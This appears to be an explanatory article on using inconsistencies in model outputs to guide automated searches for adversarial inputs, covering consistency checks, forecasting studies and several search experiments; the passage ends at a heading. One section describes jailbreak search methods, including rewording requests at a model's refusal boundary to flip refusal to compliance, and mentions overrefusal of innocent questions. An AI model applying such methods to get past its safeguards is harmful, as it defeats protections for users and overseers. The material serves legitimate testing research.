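# Using inconsistencies in model outputs to direct the search for adversarial inputs

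## What is an inconsistency, and how could it direct a search?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give two answers that cannot both be right. A tester can spot such an inconsistency without knowing the right answer, so it can reveal an error even on questions whose answers nobody can check. People who test models for safety and reliability spend much of their effort looking for inputs that make a model fail, and some have tried using inconsistencies to guide that search.

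Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give a simple example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the cup, so whatever Argentina's real prospects, the model should put the team's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If the model answers 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, though nobody can tell which from the numbers alone. The model may be overrating Argentina's chance of winning the cup, underrating its chance of surviving the group stage, or both.

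A bettor who could trade at prices set by the model's probabilities could profit from this pair without any opinion on football. She sells a ticket for 50 cents that pays one euro if Argentina wins the cup, and buys a ticket for 40 cents that pays one euro if Argentina survives the group stage. She is then 10 cents ahead, and if she has to pay out on the first ticket, she collects the same sum on the second.

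### Checking answers without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues turn the example into a general rule. Call the model f, its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and the true answers, which may be unknown, y₁, y₂ and so on. The rule needs a relation P among inputs and a relation Q among answers, such that whenever the inputs satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q. People have to be able to verify both relations for themselves. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

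P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the football case, x₁ is the question about the title and x₂ is the question about the group stage. P is the relation "the first event cannot happen without the second", and Q is "the second number is at least as large as the first". A rule of this kind is a consistency check, and it fails when the inputs satisfy P but the model's outputs break Q.

If the outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong. The true answers satisfy Q, so the outputs would satisfy it too if they were all correct. This argument doesn't require knowing the value of any yᵢ.

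In the simplest checks, P holds when two questions mean the same thing, and Q holds when the answers match or are close. Other checks require the answers to follow an order. For instance, the men's 100-metre world record forecast for a later year must not be higher than the one forecast for an earlier year.

Such checks are most useful where no answer key exists. A forecast cannot be marked right or wrong until the outcome is known. A chess program may play so far above human level that no person can mark its evaluation of a position. A court that jails a suspect never learns whether he would have offended again if released. Often people could label the right answers, but it would cost too much to do so for the millions of inputs that a thorough test of a language model may need.

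The idea is older than language models. Software testers have long faced the oracle problem, which is that a test needs some way to decide whether the program passed, but for many programs nobody has the correct outputs to compare against. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way around this problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester need not know the square of 7,919 to know that −7,919 has the same square, so a program that returns different results for the two has a bug. In general, the tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and reports a failure if the outputs break the expected relation. Testers call this a metamorphic relation, which is another name for a consistency check. Once someone has written the relation, it can be used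 to check any number of automatically generated pairs. Fluri and colleagues describe their framework as metamorphic testing for questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to obtain.

Although an inconsistency shows that a model has a fault, Fluri and colleagues concede that passing a check does not show that it is free of faults. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question is useless, but it passes the Argentina check, since 50 is not less than 50. It also gives equal answers to paraphrases, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%.

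The inference also requires that P implies Q. It does in the World Cup example, but this is less certain in ordinary language, where a paraphrase can change a question's meaning. Two different answers may then both be right, which makes the failed check a false alarm. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception. They call this a preference for soundness (every violation is a real fault) over completeness (the test finds all faults). Looser rules would flag more possible faults, but people would have to check them.

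### Adversarial inputs and the people who look for them

The target model is the model under test. An adversarial input is an input that someone deliberately finds or builds to make the target model fail. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of how to detect attacks from a model's internal workings, includes both unsafe and incorrect behaviour among the failures that such inputs are meant to cause. On that broad reading, a question that leads a model to contradict itself counts as an adversarial input, even if it is about a harmless topic such as football.

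A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a chat model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) distinguish adversarial attacks, which aim at erroneous output, from jailbreaks, which aim at output that breaches safety guidelines, but they call the difference subtle. Because usage varies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy and glossary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), to provide a common language for attacks on AI systems.

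Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose, by hand or automatically, in order to find its failures before others do. Every red-teaming exercise needs a judge, that is, a person, a classifier or another language model that decides whether a given response counts as a failure. With a judge in place, testers can compute an attack success rate. For a test set D of requests, it is

attack success rate = (1/|D|) · Σᵢ I(qᵢ)

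where qᵢ is the attack's version of the i-th request and I(qᵢ) is 1 if the judge counts the response as a failure and 0 if not. An attack that succeeds on 30 of 100 requests has a rate of 30%.

The formula is less objective than it looks, because its result depends on how I is defined. Lin and colleagues contrast studies that look for stock phrases of apology in the response with studies that ask a language model for a verdict. These two methods can disagree about the same response, so success rates from different papers are often not comparable. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists standardising such measurements as an open research problem.

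Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs, usually through the developer's paid interface. With white-box access, they also have the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its internal activations, and its gradients, which show how a small change at one point in the computation would alter the result. Black-box access is enough to run a consistency check, because the check compares outputs. Outsiders usually have only black-box access to the best-known commercial models.

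### The parts of an automated search

A model is consistent if it satisfies the rule for all inputs. Proving this is infeasible for most rules, but a single counterexample disproves it. Testers therefore look for a counterexample, though these may be very rare in a strong model.

The same difficulty arises for other kinds of failure. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) treated auditing a language model as an optimisation problem, in which a program searches for an input and an output that together match a behaviour specified in advance, such as a harmless-looking prompt that the model continues with toxic text. They note that few inputs qualify and that text changes in discrete steps, so the program cannot move gradually from one candidate to the next. Even so, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's Gemini models, reports that the search for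 jailbreaks has moved steadily from human ingenuity to automated methods.

Lin and colleagues divide an automated search into a state space (the possible inputs), a search goal (the score to raise) and a search operation (the method for changing one input into the next). The inputs may be whole prompts, or only an ending attached to a fixed request. Some methods change an input by asking a second language model to rewrite the prompt. Others splice two prompts together and add random changes, and those with white-box access can use gradients to choose which word to replace. A search usually starts from one or more inputs, called seed prompts, and has a query budget, which limits the number of calls to the target model.

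Suppose a search uses the forecaster's inconsistency as its score. The search can try any pair of questions of the form "will this team win?" and "will this team survive the group stage?", and its operation is to change the team or the wording. The score is the forecaster's first answer minus its second, in percentage points. Any score above zero is a contradiction, because a team can't win without surviving the group stage.

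| Step | Change to the previous best pair | Wins the cup | Survives the group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (seed: Argentina) | 50% | 55% | −5 |
| 2 | another team | 30% | 80% | −50 |
| 3 | first question reworded | 52% | 55% | −3 |
| 4 | second question reworded | 52% | 49% | +3 |

The search discards the second pair, keeps the third, and finds a contradiction at the fourth. If the judge had answered only "contradiction" or "no contradiction", the first three pairs would have received the same answer, and the search would have had no reason to prefer one to another. A graded score shows which pairs are closer to a contradiction. An inconsistency signal is a number of this kind, computed from several outputs to measure how far they disagree or break a check. Only experiments can show whether a real model's answers shift gradually enough for this method to work. Fluri and colleagues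 tried a search of this type on a chess program.

### Two uses of a contradiction

In that example, the search's score measures contradiction, which is also what the search aims to find. Most red-teaming looks for other failures, such as the model explaining how to commit a crime. An inconsistency signal could be used in such a search only as a proxy for those failures.

Lin and colleagues distinguish searches with a direct goal, which use the judge's verdict itself, from searches with a proxy goal, which raise some other quantity that tends to accompany success. Proxy goals are common, and a popular one is the likelihood that the model opens its reply with words of agreement, because a model that has begun to agree tends to carry on. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* asks whether adversarial optimisation could find jailbreaks by aiming at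 something better than that opening. Proxies narrow the search and speed it up, but their link to real success can be weak. Lin and colleagues warn that the correlation between success and one widely used proxy, the linguistic complexity of the prompt, varies considerably between models. None of the twenty entries in their table of search methods uses inconsistency as its goal.

Inconsistency thus has two possible uses in a search, which are easy to confuse. In the first, the contradiction is itself the failure that the tester is looking for. Examples are the impossible pair of forecasts and a model that would grant a suspect bail only if his criminal record were worse. *Foundational Challenges* adds another when it calls for red-teaming methods that generate inputs on which a model's behaviour contradicts its own explanation of that behaviour. In the second use, the contradiction is a clue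 that some other failure is nearby, such as a false statement, a lie or a harmful answer. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might one day expose dishonest answers. Their suggestion assumes that it is easier for a model to be consistent when it tells the truth, but they did not test this.

For jailbreaks, the idea behind the second use is roughly as follows. Chat models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. A request's compliance probability is the chance that a single response complies, and the refusal boundary is the set of requests for which this probability is near neither 0 nor 1. If a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, the request is at this boundary, and a small change of wording might move it across. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how models behave,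 and the rule that P implies Q does not support it.

Evidence for the first use is therefore not evidence for the second. If a search finds a hundred contradictions and the check is sound, it follows from logic alone that the search has found a hundred failures of the first kind, but it may have found no harmful answers. To support the second use, an experiment has to show that, for the same query budget, a judge finds more failures of the other kind when the signal guides the search than when it does not.

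A search guided by inconsistency can miss dangerous failures and flag harmless requests. A model that complies with a dangerous request in every wording and on every try has failed as badly as it can, but its behaviour is entirely consistent. Lin and colleagues use the word "overkill" for refusals of innocent questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a process on a computer. If a model refuses that question in one wording and answers it in another, the inconsistency is real, but the mistake is the refusal. The check gives the same result for a dangerous request that the model refuses once and answers once, so a judge has to look at the request to tell the two cases apart.

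## Which inconsistencies can be measured, and how reliable are they?

A search recomputes its score at every step, so an inconsistency signal is more useful if it takes few calls to the target model and is rarely high when nothing is wrong. The available signals differ widely on both counts.

### Comparing answers to related questions

Testers can put one question to the model in several wordings. If P(Aᵢ) is the probability the model gives for the i-th wording, Fluri and colleagues score the disagreement as

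max over i, j of |P(Aᵢ) − P(Aⱼ)|

The spread in a model's answers to different wordings of a question is the highest answer minus the lowest, so answers of 30%, 35%, 35% and 50% score 0.2. Each wording takes one model call. When the output is a choice, such as refusing or complying, testers can count how often it changes between wordings.

Negation is cheaper, because it takes two calls. An event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 1, so the violation is

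|P(A) + P(not A) − 1|

A model that gives P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.5 has a total of 1.2, which is a violation of 0.2.

For quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, Fluri and colleagues asked for forecasts for five different years and scored the violation as (1 − ρ)/2. Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts are in the required order and −1 if they are fully reversed. The score depends only on the order, so if two neighbouring forecasts out of five are swapped, ρ is 0.9 and the violation is 0.05, whether they differ by ten climbers or ten thousand.

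Bayes' rule links four forecasts. The probability that A and B both happen equals P(A|B) · P(B), where P(A|B) is the probability of A if B happens. It also equals P(B|A) · P(A). The violation is

√|P(A|B) · P(B) − P(B|A) · P(A)|

Suppose a model gives P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.4, P(A|B) = 0.6 and P(B|A) = 0.3. Then P(A|B)P(B) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while P(B|A)P(A) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the model has in effect given two different probabilities that both events happen. They differ by 0.09, and the square root of 0.09 is 0.3.

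The square root makes small gaps look large. Two products that differ by 0.04 score 0.2, the same as a negation pair that is off by 20 percentage points. So the four scores aren't on a common scale, even though they all run from 0 to 1.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried to fix this by measuring every violation in money. They treat the model's probabilities as prices offered by an automated market maker, which moves its prices as people trade. The score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee however the events turn out. For negation, with p = P(A) and q = P(not A), it is

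−2 · log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores about 0.01, while the pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores about 0.06, although both totals are 0.1 away from 1. The second pair's higher score seems right, since a model that gives A an 89% chance should give its opposite 11%, and 1% is too low by a factor of eleven.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a more general measure, the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake from the best possible set of bets against the model. In the example with 0.7 and 0.5, a bettor sells two tickets that each pay 50 cents, one if A happens and one if it doesn't. She collects 35 + 25 = 60 cents and pays out 50 whatever happens, so she makes 10 cents on a total stake of $1, a score of 0.1. A computer can find the best bets quickly for any collection of events whose logical relations are known. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a score of zero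 means that some coherent set of probabilities fits all the answers, so no further check of the same answers could find a contradiction, a guarantee that the hand-written checks above don't offer.

The same pair of forecasts scores 0.2, 0.04 or 0.1, depending on the formula. A threshold from one paper therefore means little in another.

### Comparing several answers to one question

A model can also contradict itself when the input doesn't change at all. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, note that this can happen even when the model always picks its most probable next word, because of differences in hardware and software. If k samples of one prompt fall into categories, a simple score is

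1 − (number of samples in the largest category)/k

Seven refusals and three compliant answers to the same prompt give a score of 0.3. The method uses no paraphrases, so a bad paraphrase can't distort the score. Like any consistency check, it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. The score is also noisy when few answers are sampled. For example, five compliant answers out of ten are compatible with a compliance probability between about 0.2 and 0.8.

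Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. Language models build text out of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position they compute a probability for every possible next token. Token-level entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

where the sum runs over the possible tokens t. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token. It takes only one call, but it requires the token probabilities, which white-box access provides and which some commercial interfaces supply in part or not at all.

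Its weakness is that it counts differences of wording as uncertainty. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The first word of its reply is "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "The" (as in "The capital is Canberra") with probability 0.3, and "Sydney" with probability 0.3. The entropy of the first word is 1.09, using natural logarithms. But the first two openings lead to the same answer, so the model has a 70% chance of answering Canberra and a 30% chance of answering Sydney. The entropy of the answer is 0.61.

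Semantic entropy estimates how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary in meaning. A tester samples several full replies, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy from each group's share of the replies. This works with black-box access, though a second model usually has to do the grouping. Ten replies contain 45 pairs, and comparing them all can take more compute than generating the replies. Papers differ in how they group replies and whether they weight them by probability, so their values aren't interchangeable.

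| Signal | Access | Calls to the target model for one score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across paraphrases | black-box | one per wording |
| Negation | black-box | 2 |
| Monotonicity | black-box | one per date (5 in Fluri and colleagues' tests) |
| Bayes' rule | black-box | 4 |
| Disagreement across repeated samples | black-box | one per sample, often ten or more |
| Token-level entropy | token probabilities | 1 |
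| Semantic entropy | black-box, plus a model to sort replies | one per sample, often ten or more |

Repeating questions to reduce random variation increases the number of calls. Fluri and colleagues asked each question three or six times and took the median, so a single Bayes score took 12 or 24 calls instead of four. Testers can also compare the answers of two different models, but when the answers disagree, either model may be wrong.

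### How consistent are forecasting models?

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues applied the first four checks to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and counted any score above 0.2 as a strong violation.

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

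GPT-4 did far better on everything except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues conclude that more complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. This is plausible, but the square root in the Bayes formula explains part of the gap between the last row and the others, and 58.8% is only 30 of 51 sets of questions. In many of its worst negation failures, GPT-3.5-turbo misread the question, either overlooking the word "not" or giving the probability of the opposite event. GPT-4 didn't have this problem, and instructing it to consider the opposite question lowered its negation violations further.

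Some of these violations could be due to chance. To test this, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times word for word, instead of using four paraphrases. Strong violations fell from around 30% to 6%, so chance accounts for less than 20% of them. They ran this control only on the weaker model. Both models also tended to answer in multiples of 5%, but this rounding adds at most about 0.05 to some of the scores.

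Paleka and colleagues extended the tests to ten checks and to newer models, including o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A check failed if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01, roughly the profit available when a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites, and 52% and 53% on questions generated from news articles. These rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, because the threshold was much stricter. At even odds, a negation gap of 0.1 was enough to fail, whereas Fluri and colleagues required a gap of more than 0.2.

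The failure rate also depends on the type of rule. o1-mini failed only 27% and 18% of the checks on pairs in which one event implies the other. Such a rule only requires one number to be no larger than another, so moderate noise often doesn't break it, whereas almost any noise breaks an equation. But o1-mini failed 48% of the checks on "A or B", even though these also allow a range of answers.

More recent models still give inconsistent forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, with a news search. The questions came out between May and July 2026, after the model's training data ended, and a second language model wrote the negations and other related questions. The squared error on negation was 0.047. If this is a plain average of squared gaps, it corresponds to a typical gap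 of about 22 percentage points, though a few large gaps can dominate such an average. GPT-4's mean gap in 2023 was 10 points, but the two figures don't show which model is more consistent, because squaring gives more weight to large gaps and the questions were different.

Yuan and colleagues also averaged ten independent runs of the forecaster. Violations of the rules on negations and on sets of exclusive outcomes fell by 42%, and violations of monotonicity fell by 53%. If the inconsistencies were pure noise, averaging should have cut the squared gaps by 90%, or the absolute gaps by about 68%. Around half of the inconsistency remained, and more runs would not remove most of it. But noise seems to matter more here than in Fluri and colleagues' control, perhaps because a forecaster that searches the news can find different articles on each run.

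There is some contrary evidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, reports excellent scores for most models on two checks: whether mutually exclusive outcomes have compatible probabilities, and whether, for example, Bitcoin above $220,000 is rated no likelier than Bitcoin above $200,000. These checks compare outcomes of the same event. If a model sees those outcomes together, it can make their probabilities consistent, which it cannot do when each question comes in a separate conversation. The checks may also be easier to pass. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the standard axioms of rational choice in language models, but substantially fewer in models that spent more tokens on reasoning.

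A search would benefit if inconsistent forecasts also tended to be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so the forecasters that violated negation more on the news questions were, if anything, more accurate.

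These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations also compare different forecasters, whereas a search requires predicting which questions a single model gets wrong. Paleka and colleagues mention a study by Raj and colleagues (2023) that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions.

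### Checks on ordinary language tasks

The largest test outside forecasting, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), gives some evidence about individual inputs. It catalogues 191 consistency checks for language tasks, drawn from a search of 1,024 papers. A program called LLMorph implements 36 of these checks and was used to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

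On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2. The rate varied much more between checks, from almost zero to 80%. The check with the 80% rate swaps two people or things whose relation has a direction, such as parent and child, and the model should then reverse the relation. Cho and colleagues suspect that some violation rates in this task were inflated because several answers can be right, although they list this check among those with few false alarms.

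The data came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare the consistency checks with ordinary marking of the original inputs:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check passed | about 53% of tests | about 27% |
| Check failed | about 11% | about 10% |

The checks thus missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. The original answer was wrong about half the time when a check failed and about a third of the time when it passed, so a failed check is only modest evidence that the model got the original question wrong. In the other half of the failures, the original answer was right, so any mistake must be in the answer to the altered input, and grading only the original answer would have missed it.

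Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine faults and 38% to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a shorter paper on the program, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the check and the task. Multiplying 18% by 62% gives a rough estimate that about 11% of the tests exposed a genuine fault. The estimate is rough because the sample included up to three violations from every combination of model, task and check, however often that combination failed.

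### Where the false alarms come from

The most common cause was an altered input that no longer had the intended relation to the original. Some checks add typing errors and expect the same answer, but in one case the program turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few people could read. Whether a synonym swap is valid can depend on the task. Zheng and colleagues use "good" and "excellent" as an example of a swap that should leave a text's rating unchanged. This works if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. The rating may rightly go up on a finer scale, as Cho and colleagues point out about "great" and "superb".

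Even paraphrases checked by hand can change a question's meaning. Fluri and colleagues checked theirs this way and warned that some faulty ones might remain. In one of their published examples, the original question is about a conflict between the United States and China that causes at least 100 deaths, and the paraphrase uses "casualties" instead of "deaths". In military usage, casualties include the wounded, so a model that gives the second question a higher probability may be right both times.

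A question can also have two acceptable answers. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I might answer "son" one time and "successor" another. Both are correct, but a check that requires identical answers reports a fault. Such cases made up 24% of the false alarms in the relation-naming task.

The remaining source of error is the comparison of answers. Software can compare two probabilities exactly, but comparing free text requires a judgement about meaning. LLMorph uses a small language model to score the similarity of answers, and treats them as equivalent if the score is at least 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because this method treated "unknown" and a longer statement with the same meaning as different answers. A lower threshold would remove some of these false alarms but hide some real contradictions. Cho and colleagues chose thresholds that kept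 75% of the genuine violations in a preliminary sample.

Repeating failed tests and keeping only the failures that recur did little to separate genuine violations from false alarms in a study by Cho and colleagues. They ran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times each. Counting the first run, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. Among the failures they had examined by hand, 21% of the genuine violations and 23% of the false alarms recurred every time. False alarms from comparing answers usually disappeared in some runs because the model's wording changed. False alarms from faulty inputs were the most persistent, and 46% of them recurred in all ten runs. For example, if a paraphrase has changed the question, the model answers the changed question in every run.

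Changes that cannot affect the meaning are safer than paraphrases, which can drift from the original. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) gave models two sentences labelled "Premise" and "Hypothesis" and asked whether the second followed from the first. They then reversed the order of the sentences, keeping the labels attached. On one standard set of such problems, people gave the same answer 96% of the time. RoBERTa-large, a strong model of the period, did so only 64% of the time, although its accuracy in the usual order was 90%. The answers came from a fixed set, so comparing them required no interpretation. But the test is narrow. Jang and colleagues had trained RoBERTa-large on one order only, so the reversal may mostly have measured its reliance on that format.

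## Does searching for contradictions find failures that random testing misses?

When one test in five ends in a contradiction, testers can find plenty by trying random inputs. A guided search is worth using only if it finds rarer or more serious contradictions, or needs fewer calls to the target model. Showing this requires a comparison with random testing, and two of the early experiments lack a proper one.

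### A score built from logical rules

One early search looked for contradictions in models that do the sentence-pair task on which Jang and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large. Such a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, wrote down five rules that the right answers must obey:

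- Every sentence entails itself.
- If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A.
- If A entails B, then B does not contradict A.
- If A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A.
- If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

A model's final labels show only whether it breaks a rule. To get a graded score, Minervini and Riedel used the probabilities behind the labels:

inconsistency loss = max(0, p(condition) − p(conclusion))

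For the rule that contradiction works both ways, the loss is the model's probability that A contradicts B minus its probability that B contradicts A, or zero if the difference is negative. When a rule's condition has two parts, as in "if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C", the condition's probability is the smaller of the two parts' probabilities. If a model gives "A entails B" a probability of 0.9, "B entails C" 0.7 and "A entails C" 0.2, the loss is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

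A search that only raises this score may produce gibberish, and a contradiction about gibberish proves little. Minervini and Riedel therefore used a language model to measure each sentence's perplexity, roughly how surprising its words are, and rejected sentences above a limit. Their search starts from ordinary sentences, taken from the training data or written by the language model. It then edits them to raise the loss by replacing a word, deleting a phrase, or inserting a phrase from another sentence.

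One published example pairs "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" with "a man is pushing something". DAM, a small neural network of the time, had a loss of 0.01 on this pair. The search changed "pushing" to "carrying" in the second sentence, which raised the loss to 0.92. DAM then gave contradiction a probability of 93% with the edited sentence as the premise, but only about 1% with the order reversed. The perplexity limit didn't remove every odd sentence, since another published example has a dog hosting an event.

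Minervini and Riedel call the procedure especially effective, but they support this with examples rather than a success rate. They also don't compare it with random edits, which might have done well too, because these models often contradicted themselves. If one sentence contradicts another, the second should also contradict the first. On pairs from the training data, with no search, DAM broke this rule in 17% of the cases where it applied, ESIM in 10%, and cBiLSTM in 46%.

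Their main figures come from ranking existing sentence pairs, not from editing them. They took the 100 test pairs with the highest inconsistency scores for DAM, added the same pairs in reverse order, and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. DAM labelled 47.4% of this set correctly, compared with 86.3% of the ordinary test set. Most of this drop is a result of selecting pairs for inconsistency. When a model's labels for the two orders of a pair break a rule, at least one label is wrong, so a model whose labels break a rule on every pair can't score above 50%.

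A different model's score on the same set is more informative, because the way the set was chosen doesn't guarantee that score will be low. ESIM was right on 72.4% of DAM's set, compared with 87.3% of the ordinary test set. So the pairs on which DAM contradicted itself seem to have been harder for ESIM too, although the reversed order may have caused part of the difference.

### Working backwards from a contradiction

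A search can also choose a contradiction first and then look for an input that produces it. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) does this with a model that writes a one-sentence explanation for a pair of sentences and derives its label from the explanation. For example, given the premise that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair and the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model answers "entailment" and explains that snowboarding is done outside. The search then looks for another hypothesis that, with the same premise, leads the model to give a contradictory explanation.

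The method has four steps:

1. Train a second model to work in reverse, so that it takes a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to match. On test data, this model reproduced the original hypothesis word for word 33% of the time.
2. For each explanation by the target model, list statements that contradict it. A program deletes a "not", or moves the content into a sentence pattern typical of another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
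3. Have the reverse model write a hypothesis for each statement on the list.
4. Give the target model the original premise with each new hypothesis, and count a success if its new explanation is on the list.

In the snowboarding case, the reverse model generated "The guy is outside". The target model labelled this a contradiction and generated the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

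Camburu and colleagues started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations. Removing pairs that repeated the same two explanations for different hypotheses left 540. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or one for every 22 test examples. The true number may be higher, since the last step misses any contradiction whose wording differs from the list.

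They also searched the model's explanations for contradictions by hand. They read the first 50 in the test set, a sample of 20 from examples about women, and all 16 about snowboarding, and found no contradictions. They say this is not a proper baseline. It is a weak one because few of the 50 explanations were about the same subject, so few could contradict each other. A fairer test would have given the target model the same number of new hypotheses for each premise, without trying to elicit any particular explanation.

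This method makes one attempt at each listed contradiction. It has no score to optimise, so near misses don't guide later attempts. But it avoids a problem that Camburu and colleagues criticise in Minervini and Riedel's search, which may have to evaluate a very large number of edits, many of them ungrammatical.

When a model's explanations for its answers to two inputs contradict each other, either the model reasoned badly on at least one of the inputs, or at least one explanation misdescribes how it reached its answer. The contradiction alone doesn't show which.

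### Breeding chess positions

Of these early experiments, only the chess search by Fluri and colleagues includes a numerical comparison with random testing. It tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays better than any human. The program rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win), with 0 for a draw. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, the direction of play doesn't matter, so turning or mirroring the board should not change the rating. Every test board had eight pieces, the same four for each side.

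The search used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selecting, combining and altering them. Each board's fitness, the score that decides whether it is selected, was the gap between two ratings:

fitness(B) = |rating(B) − rating(B turned by 180°)|

The algorithm begins with 1,000 random boards and repeats three operations:

- **Selection:** It draws a random group, a tenth of the population, and keeps the boards with the largest gaps as parents.
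- **Crossover:** It exchanges matching pieces between two parents, for instance the white and black knights on one board for the two bishops on the other.
- **Mutation:** It makes a small random change to each board, such as moving a piece, changing whose turn it is, replacing one type of piece on both sides, or turning the board.

The algorithm starts again with 1,000 new random boards after 20 generations, or sooner if a stopping rule applies. It continues until it has analysed 50,000 boards, the same number as the random search. It needs only black-box access because it uses only Leela's ratings.

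Leela looks ahead before it rates a position, and it is stronger when it examines more possibilities, called search nodes. The table shows the share of boards whose gap exceeded each threshold when Leela used 1,600 nodes.

| Search | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
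| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

The random search found about five boards with a gap above 0.75, and the three genetic runs found about 45, 100 and 40. Fluri and colleagues describe this as up to nine times more failures, although the second run found about twenty times more. The exact ratio is unreliable because the random search's count is so small and, after rounding, could be anything from three to seven. Still, all three genetic runs found far more boards than the random search at every threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. The second run also found a gap above 1, larger than any in the random search.

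Small gaps became less common, falling from 15.0% of boards to about 9%, as one might expect from a search for extremes. A random search draws each board independently, so its results reflect boards in general. The genetic algorithm produces many descendants from a board with a gap of 0.6 and few or none from a board with a gap of 0.06. Some descendants of the first board have a gap that is as large or larger. In others, moving or exchanging a piece removes whatever caused Leela's inconsistency, and the gap nearly disappears. This process would produce more boards with large gaps, more with almost none, and fewer in between.

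### How fair was the chess comparison?

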